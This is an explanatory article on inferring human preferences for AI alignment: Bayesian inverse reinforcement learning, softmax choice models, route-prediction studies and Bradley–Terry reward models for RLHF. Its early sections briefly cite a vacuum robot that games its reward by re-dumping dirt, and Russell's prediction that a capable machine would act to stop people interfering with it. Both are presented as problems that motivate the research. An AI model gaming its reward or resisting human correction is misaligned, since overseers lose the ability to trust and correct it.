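# Inferring human intent from data: the statistical foundations of AI alignment

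## What does it mean to infer a person's goals from data?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what people want. This is difficult partly because nobody can observe another person's goals directly. A machine has to infer them from the options people pick, the tasks they demonstrate, the answers they prefer, and the instructions they type. Statisticians have long estimated hidden quantities from noisy evidence, and much alignment research applies their methods, treating the person's goal as the hidden quantity and the person's behaviour as the evidence.

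For example, a travel assistant program might book flights for one user, with one cheap flight and one fast flight on every route. The user is either price-minded, valuing the cheap flight at 2 and the fast one at 0, or time-minded, with those values reversed. At the start, the program has no record of which she is, only her bookings.

### Why designers infer an objective instead of writing it down

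Writing the objective down works for chess, where the rules define winning, but it is harder for driving. The *Encyclopedia of Machine Learning* lists some of what a good driver balances: speed, following distance, lane preference, the frequency of lane changes, and distance from the curb. Most drivers balance these without thinking, and few could say how many metres of following distance they would give up for one more kilometre per hour. Engineers therefore tend to infer the objective informally, by writing a first formula, watching what the machine does with it, and adjusting the numbers until the behaviour looks right.

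A formula that is only slightly off can also go badly wrong. In a textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt earns the most by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, indefinitely. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) traces many such failures to how people write objectives. A designer makes sure the formula works in certain training situations, but the machine then meets a new kind of terrain that the designer never considered. The paper proposes treating the written formula as one more observation about what the designer wants, and interpreting it in light of the situations for which it was written. Designers would then not have to choose between writing an objective and having the machine infer one.

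The best-known general argument for inference comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Russell gives the name "standard model" to the usual way of building AI, in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it. He considers it unworkable outside the laboratory. People can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would, he expects, take steps in advance to stop anyone from interfering with it. In place of the standard model he puts three principles, which he set out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

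1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Either of Russell's two reasons could hold without the other. Engineers see every day that people struggle to write objectives down. The claim about interference is a prediction about more capable machines, and a designer who doubts it could still find the three principles sound advice.

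Historically, researchers have also studied how to infer goals for reasons other than safety. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) proposed two uses: letting a machine acquire an expert's skill, and finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Control engineers had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s under the name inverse optimal control.

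### The basic terms

A *reward function* assigns each outcome or action a number that measures how much the person wants it. Many writers call it a *utility function* when only single choices are involved. The travel example has two candidate reward functions, one for each kind of user. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses an action in each situation.

Many tasks involve a chain of decisions and are usually described as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states (situations), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Suppose the travel assistant can also wait for a better fare. The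 state is then today's fares and the number of days left, the actions are to book or to wait, and waiting has some probability of leading to a higher fare. The value of a policy is the average of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … over everything that might happen, where γ is the discount factor and R(s₀), R(s₁), R(s₂) are the rewards of the states along the way.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest value. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from behaviour and everything in the problem description except the reward function, and searches for the reward function. Ng and Russell defined IRL for optimal behaviour. Later researchers mostly assume that behaviour is only nearly optimal, since people make mistakes.

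Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to infer a person's reward function instead of copying what she does: the reward function is usually the most compact description of a task and the one that carries over best to new conditions. For example, a user might always book the 6 a.m. flight because it is the cheapest. If the airline cancels that flight, a program that has only copied her habit has no basis for choosing another, while a program that has learned she prefers low fares can look for the next cheapest.

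*Value learning* is the broader aim of having a machine learn what people value instead of giving it a fixed objective. IRL is one way to do this.

### Instructions, intentions, preferences and values

"What the user wants" can refer to her instruction, her intention, her preferences or her values. Suppose she types a request for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. Her instruction is the request as written. Her intention is what she means to bring about by it, presumably to be in Lisbon that evening without spending much. Booking a flight that is three euros cheaper but has a nineteen-hour stopover would follow her instruction but not achieve what she intended. Her preferences rank all the flights an airline might offer her, including those for trips she has not yet thought of. Her values are what she holds to be good or right, for instance that people ought to fly less, and may conflict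 with the other three.

An instruction can also be evidence about preferences. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) discusses a user who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". Taken as a command, the sentence picks out one flight. If that flight is expensive, a program that looked only at the booking might conclude that the user likes expensive flights. But she named the airline and not the price, so she probably chose the flight for its airline, and she may well prefer to pay less when other things are equal.

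Developers of commercial systems make similar distinctions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's language model Claude should behave, separates a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them and from background standards the user may never mention. Someone who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them.

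Statistical methods are mostly designed to infer preferences, because a reward function can express them by assigning a number to each option. Researchers disagree about whether preferences are the right target or only a stand-in for values.

### Bayes' rule and the travel assistant

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(goal | data) = P(data | goal) × P(goal) / P(data)

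P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of a goal before we see the data. P(data | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed behaviour if the person had that goal. P(goal | data) is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal once we have seen the data. P(data) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all possible goals, and we divide by it only so that the posteriors add up to 1.

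Assume now that a price-minded user takes the cheap flight 88% of the time and a time-minded user takes it 12% of the time. These figures are an assumption about how people choose, and the next section derives them from the values 2 and 0. If the program starts with equal priors and the user books the cheap flight once, the calculation is short:

| | Price-minded | Time-minded |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
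| Likelihood of a cheap booking | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Posterior (each product divided by 0.50) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The posterior becomes the prior for the next booking. If she books a second cheap flight, the probability that she is price-minded rises to 98%. If she books a fast flight instead, it returns to 50%. Each cheap booking multiplies the odds that she is price-minded by a little over 7, and each fast booking divides them by the same number.

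In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) apply the rule round by round to a larger flight-booking task. They point out that the order of the evidence makes no difference, so booking a cheap flight and then a fast one leads to the same conclusion as booking them in reverse. That holds only if the user's goal stays constant and each booking is a fresh decision. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the person follows one policy throughout, which earlier events do not alter. If the user rebooks last month's flight out of habit, the second booking is weaker evidence than the jump from 88% to 98% suggests.

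*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents Bayesian IRL as a way to put Russell's principles into practice. The prior represents the machine's initial uncertainty, the person's demonstrations are the human behaviour it learns from, and the posterior guides a policy meant to perform well under the person's true reward function.

### Five choices behind every inference

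Bayes' rule specifies only how to update beliefs about a person's goals from data. The system's designer still has to supply the set of possible goals, a prior over them, a model of how goals affect behaviour, the data, and a rule for acting on the result.

The travel example has two possible goals, while *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses 624. For each of four flight features (departure time, duration, number of stops and price), a simulated user may have a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. The list of possible goals is short enough for a computer to apply Bayes' rule exactly. Ramachandran and Amir let the reward of each state be any number within a bound, which makes the set of possible goals infinite, so they had to approximate the posterior by sampling from it.

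A larger set of goals can describe more kinds of people, but no amount of data can raise the probability of a goal outside the set. Suppose the user cares equally about price and time, and in ten bookings takes each flight five times. The posterior is still 50%, as it was before she booked anything. Yet a price-minded user would split her bookings evenly only about 3 times in 1,000, and so would a time-minded one. The bookings are strong evidence against both goals, but the posterior doesn't reflect this.

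The prior matters most when there is little data. If the program had started out 90% sure that its user was price-minded, one fast booking would have lowered that probability to 55%, compared with 12% when starting from equal priors. Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing a prior that suits the task. For example, when most states probably have negligible reward, they use a prior that peaks at zero.

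The *behavioural model* is the assumption that links a person's goals to their actions and supplies the likelihood. In the example, it is the 88%. If it instead assumed that people always take the better option, one cheap booking would rule out the time-minded goal for good. A later fast booking would then be impossible under either goal, and Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes this limiting case, in which every choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward function. Most researchers leave room for error, usually by assuming Boltzmann rationality, a model in which people choose better options exponentially more often, but not always.

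Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of behavior can count as choices, including demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot's arm aside and switching the robot off. A person who switches the robot off could have done nothing, so her choice is evidence that stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do. The options a person passes over are therefore as much a part of the data as the one she takes. If the fast flight had sold out, both kinds of user would have booked the cheap one, and the booking would be no evidence of which kind a user is. Jeon and colleagues warn that the alternatives are often unobserved, and that a wrong guess about them can lead to a wrong inference.

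The usual rule for choosing an action is to take the one with the highest expected value, which is its average value over the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. If a compromise flight is worth 1.5 to either kind of user, and the two goals are equally likely, the program should book the compromise, because the cheap and the fast flight are each worth only 1 on average. The cheap flight becomes the better choice only when the probability that the user is price-minded exceeds 75%. A program that acted on the single most probable goal would never book the compromise. Ramachandran and Amir proved more generally that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is best for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

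A program can act well even when its inference is poor, because many different beliefs can lead to the same action. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore keep the belief, the choice policy and the final action separate. Here every probability above 75% leads to the same booking, so a long run of good bookings would not show that the program's estimate of its user is accurate.

Russell points out that averaging is valid only when no further evidence about the objective can arrive. Suppose the program still gives each kind of user a 50% probability, but it can ask the user which kind she is without losing any value, and she will answer truthfully. It can then book her a flight worth 2 whichever kind she is, whereas the best it could do by averaging was 1.5.

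## How does a choice become evidence about a goal?

The 88% in the travel example comes from a formula that turns the values of the options into the chances of choosing them. If option a has value r(a), the probability that a person picks it is

P(a) = exp(β·r(a)) / Σ exp(β·r(b))

where the sum runs over every option b on offer, including a itself. The *rationality parameter* β is zero or more and measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1, a price-minded user, who values the cheap flight at 2 and the fast one at 0, books the cheap flight with probability e²/(e² + e⁰) = 7.39/8.39, or 88%. For a time-minded user the same sum gives 12%.

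Machine-learning researchers call this formula the softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit. A person who chooses according to it is called *Boltzmann-rational*, after the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which has the same form. The formula can be derived in at least two independent ways, each with a different interpretation of the randomness in people's choices.

### Luce's choice axiom

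In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from an axiom about how choices from different menus relate. Suppose a user books the cheap flight three times as often as the fast one when a website offers only those two. Under the axiom, adding a night train may reduce her bookings of both flights, but by the same proportion, so she still books the cheap flight three times as often as the fast one.

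If the axiom holds and every option has some chance of being picked, then each option has a fixed positive weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the total weight of the options on the menu. To find the weights, we can set the fast flight's weight to 1 and set every other option's weight to how often she picks it relative to the fast flight. She picks the cheap flight three times as often, so its weight is 3. On any menu, the probabilities have the same ratios as the weights and add up to 1, so the weights determine them.

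The axiom does not specify how an option's weight depends on its value. The usual further assumption is that only differences in value matter, so adding the same amount to every option's value does not change the choice probabilities. Raising an option's value by a given amount must then multiply its weight by the same factor, whatever its starting value. The only continuous functions with this property are exponentials, which give the softmax formula. The added assumption lets a program infer differences in value from choice frequencies. At β = 1, for example, choosing one option three times as often as another corresponds to a value difference of ln 3, or about 1.1.

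### Random utility

Economists derive the same formula by assuming that a person never makes a mistake. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this tradition and its links with machine learning. The total value of an option is r(a) + ε(a), where r(a) is the part an observer can model. The shock, ε(a), covers everything the person knows about the option that the observer doesn't, such as that a colleague is on the fast flight or that a voucher expires tomorrow. She always takes the option with the highest total, but her choices look partly random to an observer who can't see the shocks.

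Suppose each shock is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Option a wins with a total of x if its own shock is x − r(a) and every other option's total falls below x. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probabilities of the others gives

exp(r(a)) · e⁻ˣ · exp(−S·e⁻ˣ), where S = Σ exp(r(b)).

Integrating this over all values of x gives exp(r(a))/S, the softmax with β = 1. Shocks σ times as large give β = 1/σ. Researchers choose the Gumbel distribution largely for convenience. Rawat and Rust point out that normally distributed shocks yield no such formula and require far more computation.

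Both derivations give the same probabilities, so we can't tell from a user's choices which one is correct. But what an assistant should do may depend on the answer. Suppose a price-minded user books the fast flight. If the randomness in her choices comes from mistakes, a good assistant should have steered her towards the cheaper flight. If it comes from reasons the assistant can't see, the assistant should have left her alone.

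### Near-duplicate options

Luce's axiom fails when two options are almost the same. Suppose a user likes the cheap and the fast flight equally and books each half the time. The website then starts listing the fast flight twice, because two airlines sell seats on the same plane under different flight numbers. Nothing she cares about has changed, so she should still book the cheap flight half the time, but the softmax formula gives each of the three listings a probability of one third.

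The random-utility derivation wrongly assumes that the shocks are independent. If she has a hidden reason to take the fast flight today, that reason applies equally to both listings.

The error also affects what a program infers about the user. With the fast flight listed twice, the formula gives a price-minded user a 79% chance of booking the cheap flight and a time-minded user a 6% chance. A single cheap booking then multiplies the odds that the user is price-minded by 12 instead of 7. A program that started from equal priors would assign a 93% probability to her being price-minded instead of 88%. With the fast flight listed ten times, that probability rises to 97%, even though her booking provides no more evidence than before.

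Transport researchers meet this problem constantly, because routes through a city share streets. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review the remedies, including correction terms for overlapping routes and models with correlated shocks. They also explain that the analyst doesn't know which routes the traveller considered, a difficulty that no correction for overlap removes.

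### The rationality parameter

In the travel example, one cheap booking multiplies the odds that the user is price-minded by exp(2β), since the two flights differ in value by 2. The choice of β therefore decides how quickly the program makes up its mind:

| β | Factor on the odds per cheap booking | Probability of price-minded after one | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 73% | 88% |
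| 1 | 7.4 | 88% | 98% |
| 2 | 55 | 98% | 99.97% |

At β = 0 the user chooses at random, so her bookings carry no information about her goal. At β = 0.5 the program needs two cheap bookings to become as confident as it was after one at β = 1. If her true β is 0.5 but the program assumes 1, it will be 98% sure after two cheap bookings, when the evidence supports only 88%.

The formula depends only on the product of β and the value gap, so a careful user with mild preferences and a careless user with strong ones can produce the same bookings. Ramachandran and Amir treat β as the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well, and fix it in advance. Jeon and colleagues allow a separate β for each kind of behaviour, which makes sense if, for example, people are more reliable when comparing two finished results than when steering a robot's arm. But a single number can describe only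 how much a person errs, so it cannot capture errors that lean in one direction, such as habitually underestimating how long a connection takes.

### From single choices to plans

Many choices matter mainly for what they make possible later. Suppose booking the cheap flight at today's fare is worth 1 to a price-minded user. If she waits until tomorrow, there is an 80% chance that the fare drops and the flight is worth 2, and a 20% chance that the fare rises and the flight is worth 0. Waiting earns her nothing today, but with a discount factor of 0.9, its long-run value is 0.9 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0) = 1.44, compared with 1 for booking now.

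Researchers write this long-run value as Q*(s, a), the average discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Replacing r with Q* in the softmax formula gives a Boltzmann-rational policy. At β = 1, the price-minded user waits 61% of the time. A time-minded user, whose fast flight is worth 2 on either day, waits 45% of the time, so seeing a user wait one day raises the probability that she is price-minded only from 50% to 57%. The calculation also depends on what she believes about fares, because waiting would be different evidence about her goal if she expected them to rise.

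Ramachandran and Amir built Bayesian IRL on this policy. Given a record of states and actions (s₁, a₁), …, (sₖ, aₖ), the posterior for a reward function R is

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(β·Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) / Σ exp(β·Q*(sᵢ, b; R))]

where the product Π runs over the k steps and the sum over the actions b available at each step. This is the calculation from the travel example with more goals and longer plans. It assumes that the person really is pursuing reward at every step, and not, for instance, trying out unfamiliar options to learn about them.

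Observed choices often leave several separate clusters of plausible reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which an agent keeps choosing to return to one state, from which it moves at random to any of three states, so the reward could lie in any of the three. They see this as a further reason to average over the posterior instead of relying on the single most probable reward function.

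### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assigns probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. It describes each path ζ by a list of feature counts f(ζ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The reward of a path is θ·f(ζ), the sum of the counts, each multiplied by a weight. The task is to find the weights θ.

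Many different distributions over paths would reproduce the average feature counts in a set of recorded trips. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread distribution that still matches the averages. It expresses no preference among paths beyond what the features require. When each action has a certain outcome, as on a road map, the result is a softmax over paths:

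P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all possible paths. Finding this distribution turns out to be the same task as choosing the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is simple:

gradient = (average feature counts in the data) − (average feature counts the model predicts)

Suppose a user chooses between a direct flight and a one-stop flight on 10 trips, and takes the one-stop flight twice. The model's only feature is the number of stops. With a weight of 0 on that feature, the model predicts an average of 0.5 stops per trip, but the user averaged 0.2. The gradient is −0.3, so the weight falls until it settles at −1.39, where the model also predicts 0.2.

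Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy whose average feature counts match the driver's earns the same average reward, whatever the driver's true weights are. A program can therefore match the driver's performance without finding those weights.

A softmax over paths and a softmax over actions can give the same route different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes from A to B. One branches off at the start, and the other two share a first stretch before dividing. The path model gives each route a third. The action model splits the probability at each fork, so it gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each. On the return trip the forks come in a different order, and the action model's probabilities change. Ziebart and colleagues count this as a defect, and it generally is, because the best plan under the action model need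 not be the most probable. But if the two routes that divide later differ only in their last hundred metres, the 50–25–25 split is more sensible. The path model applies Luce's axiom to whole routes, so it gives such near-duplicates too much probability.

To compare the models, the team collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They divided the traces, which covered more than 100,000 miles, into about 13,000 trips on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They discarded short, circular and noisy trips, learned weights for 22 features from a fifth of the remainder, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

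| Model | Share of route distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Softmax over actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Softmax over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement came from learning the drivers' preferences at all, and the choice between the two softmax models added a point or two. The models differed more clearly in the probabilities they gave to the routes drivers took, where the path model's geometric mean was about three times the action model's. For a system that will act on its uncertainty, these probabilities matter more than the best single guess.

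### The same model in economics

Economists had been estimating people's rewards from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. In the standard model, a person receives new Gumbel shocks at every step and plans knowing that more will come. Rawat and Rust show that this person's choice probabilities are again a softmax and match those of a later version of maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and others published in 2010. That version counts only the randomness in the person's own choices, whereas the original also counted the randomness of the world, which biased it towards risky actions when outcomes were uncertain.

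Bayesian IRL differs from both in how the person sees her own future choices. It uses Q*, which assumes that she will choose perfectly from the next step on, even though she can err at this one. In dynamic discrete choice with σ = 1, the value of reaching a state is log Σ exp(Q) instead of the largest Q. If tomorrow offers two flights each worth 2, the choice between them is worth log(2e²) ≈ 2.69, because one of them will probably turn out to have something extra in its favour. A person who plans this way will give up a little value to keep her options open. If we assume Q*, we have to explain the same behaviour as noise, or as a liking for the actions that keep options open.

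Machine-learning researchers mostly use this shared mathematics to find a reward function for training a machine, while economists use it to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that economists could not learn directly from past data what a lower tax would do. Instead, they estimated what Danish drivers wanted from cars under the existing tax, then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could raise revenue, cut emissions and leave most citizens better off.

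The two fields also explain the randomness differently. In maximum-entropy methods, the person behaves as if she valued unpredictability for its own sake. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour and prefer the economists' account, in which the entropy term stands for rewards the observer cannot see.

### Inferring a goal before the person reaches it

The same models can estimate where someone is going from the first part of the journey. Ziebart and colleagues apply Bayes' rule with the possible destinations as the hypotheses. Roughly, a destination becomes less likely the more the path so far would be a detour on the way to it. For example, a passenger might be walking through an airport towards one of two gates, equally likely at the start. Her path so far lies on the best route to gate 1 but takes 2 units of reward off the best route to gate 2. If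 we consider only the best route to each gate, the odds in favour of gate 1 are e² to 1, a probability of 88%, by the same calculation that gave 88% for one cheap booking.

Cognitive scientists have proposed that people reason about each other in this way, and call it *inverse planning*. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested the idea in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Participants watched an animated figure move through a simple maze with three marked places, and judged at various points how likely each place was to be its goal. The researchers compared these judgements with the posteriors of several Bayesian models, which all assumed that the figure plans its route approximately rationally but represented its goal differently. A model in which the figure could change its goal along the way fitted the mid-route judgements better than one with a single fixed goal. When the figure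 doubles back, people tend to conclude that its goal has changed, while under a fixed-goal model the earlier steps must be errors.

These experiments show that people interpret actions roughly as a Boltzmann-rational model would. Because the researchers designed the figure's movements themselves, the results don't show whether people also *act* as the model assumes. Tests such as the taxi study address that question more directly.

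### Why the posterior is hard to compute

Bayes' rule takes a few multiplications when there are two kinds of traveller. But if the reward function can assign any number to each of a thousand states, the normalising term P(data) becomes an integral over a thousand dimensions. Evaluating the likelihood for even one candidate reward function takes a lot of computation, because it requires solving the whole planning problem to find Q*.

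PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampling algorithm, avoids the integral by taking a random walk through the space of reward functions. At each step, it proposes a small change to the current reward function and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the new and old posterior probabilities, in which P(data) cancels. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. To reduce planning, PolicyWalk stores the best policy for the current reward function and updates it only when a change in the rewards makes another action better, but it still has to plan many times.

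More recent methods turn the problem around. Computing Q* from rewards requires planning, but computing rewards from Q* takes one line:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (average over next states s′ of the largest Q*(s′, a′))

In the fare example, waiting has a Q* of 1.44 and tomorrow is worth 1.6 on average, so the immediate reward for waiting is 1.44 − 0.9 × 1.6 = 0, as it should be. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this shortcut to sample over Q-values instead of rewards. Each step takes much less computation, and the method also works with continuous states, but sampling is still slow in many dimensions.

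QVIRL, a method from Bajgar and colleagues, keeps the shortcut but replaces sampling with *variational inference*, which picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The team assumes that the Q-values follow a joint normal distribution. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation, and coordinates that determine how strongly any two Q-values are correlated. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions probable, while a penalty keeps the implied rewards close to the prior. The maximum of several normal variables and the average of a softmax over them have no exact formula, so the team uses standard approximations for both. QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn directly from raw pixels, and the team applied it to two Atari games.

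QVIRL is fast, but it approximates the posterior with a normal distribution, which has one peak, whereas Ramachandran and Amir expect the posterior to have several. If three quite different rewards fit the evidence, a normal distribution can only centre on one of them or spread across all three. Sampling methods don't have this limitation, so Bajgar and colleagues use samples as the reference for checking QVIRL in small grid worlds. The network's uncertainty is also trained only on the situations it receives, so they recommend adding situations that the expert never visited.

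### Corrections, comparisons and stopping a robot

A reward function assigns values to what the robot does, so it has no value for a person's push or button press. To apply the softmax formula to this kind of behaviour, Jeon and colleagues use a *grounding function*, which translates each option the person chose from into something the robot could do.

| Behaviour | Options | What each option stands for |
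|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two robot motions on display | That motion |
| Demonstration | Every motion the person could have shown | That motion |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the arm | The robot's planned motion, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Stopping | Switch off, or do nothing | Staying still from now on, or the planned motion |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what she had expected |

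The likelihood is then exp(β × the reward of the chosen motion), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. For a comparison, which has only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The last row of the table reflects a finding that people praise and punish relative to what they expected. A robot that treated praise as a fixed amount of reward would misread a user whose standards were rising.

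Suppose the travel assistant is about to book the fast flight and the user presses cancel. Cancelling is worth 1 to either kind of user, because she can then make her own arrangements. The booking is worth 0 to a price-minded user and 2 to a time-minded one. At β = 1, a price-minded user cancels 73% of the time and a time-minded user 27%, so with equal priors, one cancellation raises the probability that she is price-minded from 50% to 73%. The assistant can also use this estimate when it plans her next trip.

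A robot can combine evidence from different kinds of behaviour by multiplying their likelihoods, provided that the pieces of behaviour are independent given the reward. It can also ask next for the kind it expects to be most informative. In Jeon and colleagues' simulated environments, demonstrations were the most informative early on, and comparisons were more useful later for refining the estimate. The kind of feedback a person chooses to give is also evidence. Someone who switches a robot off could have nudged its arm instead, and presumably thought that a nudge would not be enough.

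### Routes learned from Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports what was then the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. The data came from trips that Google Maps users made over two weeks with navigation switched on, with 110 million trips used for training and 10 million from later or earlier dates used for evaluation. The road network had about 200 million states. A small neural network scored roads on general properties such as travel time, distance and road type, and most of the model's 360 million parameters were separate adjustments to those scores for individual stretches of road.

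Google learned rewards instead of copying routes because the reward of a road segment stays the same wherever the driver is going. Google can therefore compute each reward once, store it, and use an ordinary algorithm to find routes.

On the main measure, a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route. For driving worldwide, predicting the fastest route was correct 38.9% of the time. A formula with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads reached 42.8%, and the learned rewards reached 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16% over the hand-tuned formula. For mopeds and scooters the relative gain was about 24%, but on a smaller set of test cities, because two-wheeler data did not exist worldwide. Routes predicted with the learned rewards overlapped drivers' routes by 72%, compared with 69% for the hand-tuned formula, so many of the wrong predictions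 were still close to the route the driver took.

The study also compared behavioural models on nine metropolitan areas. With the richest reward function, a version of Bayesian IRL matched 49.9% of driving routes exactly and maximum-entropy IRL matched 50.1%. A hybrid, which assumes that drivers weigh up all possible paths for the next ten steps and take the best route after that, reached 50.3%. At least for predicting routes, a more detailed reward function helped far more than the choice of behavioural model. With a plain weighted sum of road features, all three models stayed near 45%.

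But some of the rewards the model learned have little to do with what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes. Since people drove through anyway, the model gave the segment a large positive reward. This improved the routes, but drivers don't especially like that road. The researchers acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences. The data may also be circular. The drivers had navigation switched on, so some of them presumably took a route because Google Maps had suggested it, and a model trained on those trips would count the suggestion as a preference.

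## How do human comparisons become the reward models that train language models?

Google's engineers could learn from roads that drivers had already chosen. Language model developers have no such record, because a user who receives a single answer has not chosen it over another. Developers therefore show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better.

These comparisons are the raw material of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in November 2026, describes the basic recipe in three steps:

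1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing the text.
2. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a rater will prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well on the reward model.

People can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, and Lambert sees this as a main reason why comparisons work so well. The preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the other one. Some companies also ask raters how strongly they prefer it, on an eight-point scale, but they usually train the reward model only on which answer was preferred.

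*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer, perhaps for its accuracy, its caution or its length. A single comparison can't show which reason mattered, but thousands of comparisons between different answers might.

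### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from the comparisons, developers need a behavioural model. They nearly always use the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which is the softmax formula with two options. If r(x, y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

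where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The rationality parameter β has disappeared because we can measure rewards in units that make it equal to 1.

Training searches for the reward function that makes the raters' actual choices most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. In practice it minimises the loss

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ the one she rejected. If the reward model gave her choice a probability of 88%, that comparison adds 0.13 to the sum. If it gave her choice only 12%, the comparison adds 2.13, so confident mistakes dominate the loss.

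The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new last layer. The old layer predicted the next word, and the new one outputs a single number. Just before that layer, the network represents the prompt and answer as a list of features φ(x, y), which has 4,096 entries in the language model LLaMA 7B. If developers train only the new layer, the reward is a weighted sum η·φ(x, y), and the gap between two answers is

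η·[φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)]

This turns the task into logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the differences between the answers' features as predictors. For example, if stating the fare adds 1.5 to an answer's reward and each extra hundred words subtracts 0.5, the reward for a 200-word answer that states the fare is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 higher than for a 100-word answer that doesn't, so a rater prefers the longer answer 73% of the time. If both answers state the fare, that feature cancels, and the comparison provides no information about its weight. In most real systems, developers train the whole network, so the features change too, but the loss function stays the same.

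### Fitting three answers by hand

Suppose our travel assistant is now a language model, and a user asks it how to get to Lisbon on Friday. Answer A recommends one flight and gives its fare, B lists every flight, and C offers general advice about booking. Raters judge each pair 30 times. A beats B 20 to 10, B beats C 20 to 10, and A beats C 24 to 6.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of one answer beating another are the ratio of their weights exp(r). If we set C's weight to 1, B's must be 2, because B beats C two times in three. A's must be twice B's, or 4. With these weights, A should beat C 4 to 1, which matches the result of 24 to 6. Taking logarithms gives rewards of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C.

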